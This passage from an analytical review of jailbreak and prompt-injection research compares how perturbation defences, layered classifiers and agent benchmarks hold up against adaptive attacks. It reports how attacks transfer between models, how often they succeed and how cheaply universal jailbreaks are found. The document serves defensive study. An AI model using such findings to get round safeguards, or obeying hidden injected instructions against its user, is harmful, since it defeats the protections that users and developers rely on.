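The defence filters out fragile attacks but has little effect on fluent prompts, so attackers who already write fluent prompts have little reason to change their approach. The defence also raised the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered from 8% to 20%.

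### How attackers respond

Defenders have to assume that attackers will adapt. Robey and colleagues tried adaptive suffixes against SmoothLLM, and these did no better than ordinary ones. But an attacker can't calculate gradients through SmoothLLM, so they had to build the suffixes on a simplified substitute for the defence. This one failed attack is therefore weak evidence that nobody could do better.

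Alotaibi and Ahmed's attackers did slightly better. In one run, prompts built on the undefended model worked 76% of the time without the perturbation defence and 54% with it. Prompts built with the defence in place worked 60% of the time against it, so adapting to the defence recovered about a quarter of the lost success rate.

Defences of other kinds have mostly failed against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate was 100% against circuit breaking, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and 71% against PIGuard, a filter that held up better than most. More than 500 people also competed to beat some of the defences. On a selected set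 of tests, at least one person succeeded on every test, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

None of those 12 defences works by randomly altering the prompt, so these results don't directly contradict Robey and colleagues. But they make it likely that a well-funded attacker would eventually beat SmoothLLM too.

Beating a defence doesn't always take a robust attack, though. Some of the 12 defences only add instructions to the prompt, and Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the attacks that beat these defences and those that worked without them. Such a defence can fail without changing the attacks people build. In another case, knowing how the defence worked raised the attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%. The gain came from exploiting that defence's design, and there is no obvious reason why doing so would help against a different model.

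There is some direct evidence that perturbation defences lead researchers, at least, to look for robust attacks. Robey and colleagues ended their paper by calling for research into "robust attacks" that low-compute randomised defences can't stop, and other researchers have since built such attacks.

### Attacks selected for robustness

*One Model Transfer to All* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that jailbreaks selected to survive one perturbation defence also got past other defences. The finished attack also worked on other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.

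Against three defences not used in the selection, selected prompts succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with 34% for unselected prompts from the same method. The selected prompts did slightly worse than the unselected ones on undefended models, so a higher success rate there can't explain the difference. However, the selected prompts might be more reliable.

The result for other models has no such control. Li and colleagues compared their finished attack only with three others, which differ from it in wording and much else. Without a matched set of prompts from the same method that were not selected for robustness, we can't tell whether the selection had any effect on transfer between models.

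An attack fitted to one defence could instead become specific to it, as some researchers once suspected of attacks on hardened image classifiers. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried the prompts built against each defence on all the others, which provides a small test of this. The table shows success rates on Vicuna from one run of 100 prompts.

| Defence on the model | Prompts built with no defence | Prompts built against the perturbation defence |
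|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 74% |
| Perturbation defence | 54% | 60% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 68% | 61% |
| Detector that reads the model's internal activity | 75% | 59% |

Fitting the prompts to the perturbation defence gained 6 percentage points against that defence but lost 7 and 16 points against two others. Li and colleagues found the opposite.

But the test is weak, because the fitted prompts had hardly become more robust. Prompts built against the refusal-encouraging system prompt got past the perturbation defence 64% of the time, more often than the prompts designed to beat it. With 100 prompts and one run, a difference of 6 points could also be due to chance.

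On Llama 2, a more resistant model, the results lean the other way. Prompts built with the perturbation defence in place succeeded more often than prompts built with no defence, and Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this largely to the prompts themselves. But every search against a defence started from the finished prompts of the undefended search, so the extra searching could have improved the prompts even without the defence.

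Both studies mostly compare different defences, not different models, so they say little about transfer.

### Attacks that beat the most resistant models

The best data on transfer between recent models come from prompt injection, a related attack on AI agents. Unlike a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, prompt injection involves a third party who hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes.

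*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses that many models share.

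Two other tests of agents found the same asymmetry. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 did so 39.1% of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks discovered on OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred better than others, and warns that different AI systems could fail together.

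This is strong evidence that attacks on resistant models tend to spread, but it doesn't show that resistance made them spread. Suppose every attack has a strength, every model has a resistance, and an attack works whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Any attack that beats the most resistant model will then beat all the others, while most attacks that beat the weakest model will fail elsewhere. We would see this asymmetry even if attackers had never adapted to a defence. This explanation would fit the link Angell and colleagues found between strength and transfer.

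Easy tasks could produce the same asymmetry. In the competition's main rounds, people beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and those 13 may have been the easiest on any model. The web-agent test is especially prone to this problem because it counts the tasks on which both models failed. Competitors could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated transfer.

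No one measured whether the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 still worked after small changes to their text. The attacks were not especially reliable even against the models they had originally beaten. When the organisers reran attacks on those models, many failed, although those from the Claude and GPT families worked again at least half the time.

A more recent test found much less transfer. *APort Vault* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents that handle payments, and replays every attack on 14 models. At the middle difficulty levels, 83 of 2,809 attacks produced a forbidden payment on at least one model. Of these, 43 worked on exactly one model, and none worked on more than five. By these counts, a success on one model carried over to any given other model about 9% of the time.

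The two results may differ because of what counted as success. *APort Vault* notes that attacks transferred much more readily when success only required the agent to request a forbidden payment. Its counts don't separate attacks on resistant models from attacks on weak ones, so they can't show whether the asymmetry exists in its data. They do show that an attack on a current model can remain largely confined to that model.

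### What layered classifiers select for

Companies that need strong protection now tend to rely on classifiers that read the conversation and block harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper from Anthropic, compares four such systems. Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that would get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as serious if it let an attacker get detailed answers to more than five.

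| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate filters for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 |
| Production system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 |

The last system looks best, but we can't rank it confidently from a single discovery, because at the previous system's rate we would expect only one or two in the same number of attempts. Experts working outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

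These classifiers probably don't select for robustness to small changes in the text. The attacks that beat the earlier design disguised the harmful content in ways the filters missed but the model could still follow. A disguise can work without being able to survive random changes to its characters, and an elaborate one might break more easily than plain language.

Whether a disguised attack transfers depends partly on whether the other model can decode the disguise. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some disguised questions that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Such attacks may therefore transfer more easily to more capable models than to weaker ones. The prompt injection competition showed a different pattern, with attacks transferring from the most resistant models to the more vulnerable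 ones.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on the other model's defences. Disguising a prompt to get past a filter doesn't help against a model that has no filter, unless the disguise also makes the model less likely to refuse. If two companies use similar filters, the same disguise may get past both.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no tests of the successful attacks on other developers' models, so it can't settle the question. Zhu and colleagues come somewhat closer, with one automated attack that got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology prompts past the classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But the same classifier screened all three models' conversations, so this mostly shows that models sharing a defence can share its weaknesses. *STACK* (2025) tested attacks built on one set of layered safeguards against a different set, and concluded that such transfer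 is potentially viable.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest another reason for caution about layering defences. They attacked a combination of six defences on Vicuna. From tests of each defence alone, they had predicted that attacks would succeed on 47% of requests, but the attacks succeeded on 57%. Adding a seventh defence, a classifier that judges whether the text is harmful, cut this to 2%. On its own, that classifier let through 3% of one kind of attack but 19% of another, even though the second attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget. A strong result against one type of attack may therefore be poor evidence of how well a defence will stop the attacks people turn to next.

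### When the harm elsewhere could be greater

Even if robust attacks do transfer better, the defence may prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose that company A's defence affects a group of attackers who would all have succeeded without it. A share $r$ of them respond by building robust attacks that beat A's defence, and the rest fail. People then use each robust attack $n$ times on other companies' models, where it works with probability $t_R$. If they had used an ordinary attack instead, it would have worked with probability $t_O$. If every success does equal harm, total harm rises only if

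$$r\,n\,(t_R-t_O)>1-r .$$

If 10% of the attackers respond this way and robust attacks work 20 percentage points more often than ordinary ones, the defence does more harm than good only when each robust attack is used more than 45 times elsewhere. If the advantage is only 2 points, the threshold rises to 450 uses. An attacker working alone would rarely reuse an attack that often, but a jailbreak posted online could easily reach those numbers. How widely attackers share their jailbreaks may therefore matter more than whether robustness improves transfer by a few points.

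The formula leaves out attackers who give up on A's model and jailbreak someone else's instead. Such switching can cancel the benefit of A's defence, but it can't make total harm higher than it was before the defence if each attacker still succeeds at most once and does equal harm on either model. Switching also doesn't require any attack to transfer, because the attacker can use an ordinary jailbreak that already works on the other model.

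Safety researchers at FAR.AI consider this a serious problem. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) write that attackers who fail against one model could "shop around" for another. In June and July 2026 they tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that an expert assembled. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

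| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random set | Universal jailbreaks, expert set |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

By their estimate, finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When ordinary attacks are this cheap and effective, a robust attack built to beat Claude Fable 5 would help an attacker little on Grok 4.5. In the formula, $t_O$ is already high, so $t_R-t_O$ is small.

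A robust attack could make more difference on a model that resists ordinary jailbreaks, but such a model may also resist attacks developed against other resistant models. In the prompt injection competition, attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked only 1% to 5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, but more than 10% of the time on every other model. Robust attacks would therefore probably add the most harm on models that stop most ordinary attacks but not the strongest ones.

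Timm and colleagues can't show how large that harm is because they excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Those attacks are the most likely to beat the four models with no universal jailbreaks. Even on the two vulnerable models, Grok and Gemini, attacks don't all spread in the same way. Some jailbreak techniques helped on both models in every area, while others sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

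The harm from each successful attack also depends on how capable the model remains under that attack. Older jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, but only 49% and 32.3% under two disguised attacks.

This protection is shrinking as models improve. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost only 7.7%. For each jailbreak they used the best of ten ways of asking, which is reasonable for a determined attacker but may overstate how well a casual one would do. In preliminary tests on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks still reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%.

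When jailbroken models perform better, an attack that transfers to another strong model does more harm, but stopping an attack on the original model also prevents more. If company A has the most capable model, each attack it stops may prevent more harm than the same attack could do on a weaker model elsewhere. Assuming that every successful attack does equal harm would then make A's defence look worse than it is.

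### Using transfer to detect jailbreaks

Transfer can also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, published in May 2026, proposes sending each prompt to one or more small models before the main one. An existing safety classifier checks the prompt and the small models' draft answers. If a jailbreak written for the large model also works on the small ones, the classifier can detect it from their harmful answers.

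The method only requires that harmful prompts produce unsafe drafts more often than harmless prompts do, so it can work even if some jailbreaks don't transfer. In tests with two kinds of automated attack, it reduced the share of jailbreaks that the classifier missed by an average of 32.4%, compared with showing the classifier only the prompt. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%, and response time rose by less than 1%.

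The improvement varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32.9%, about as large as the average. Compared with a classifier that reads the large model's finished answer, the new method missed 17.4% fewer jailbreaks on average, with a standard deviation of 44.7%. The large models were also older open ones, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. A small model may not be able to understand the elaborately disguised requests that work on the strongest current models, in which case its drafts would look harmless.

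If robust jailbreaks transfer better, this screen should catch more of them. To avoid it, attackers would need prompts that work on the large model but fail on the small ones, so the defence would reward attacks that don't transfer.
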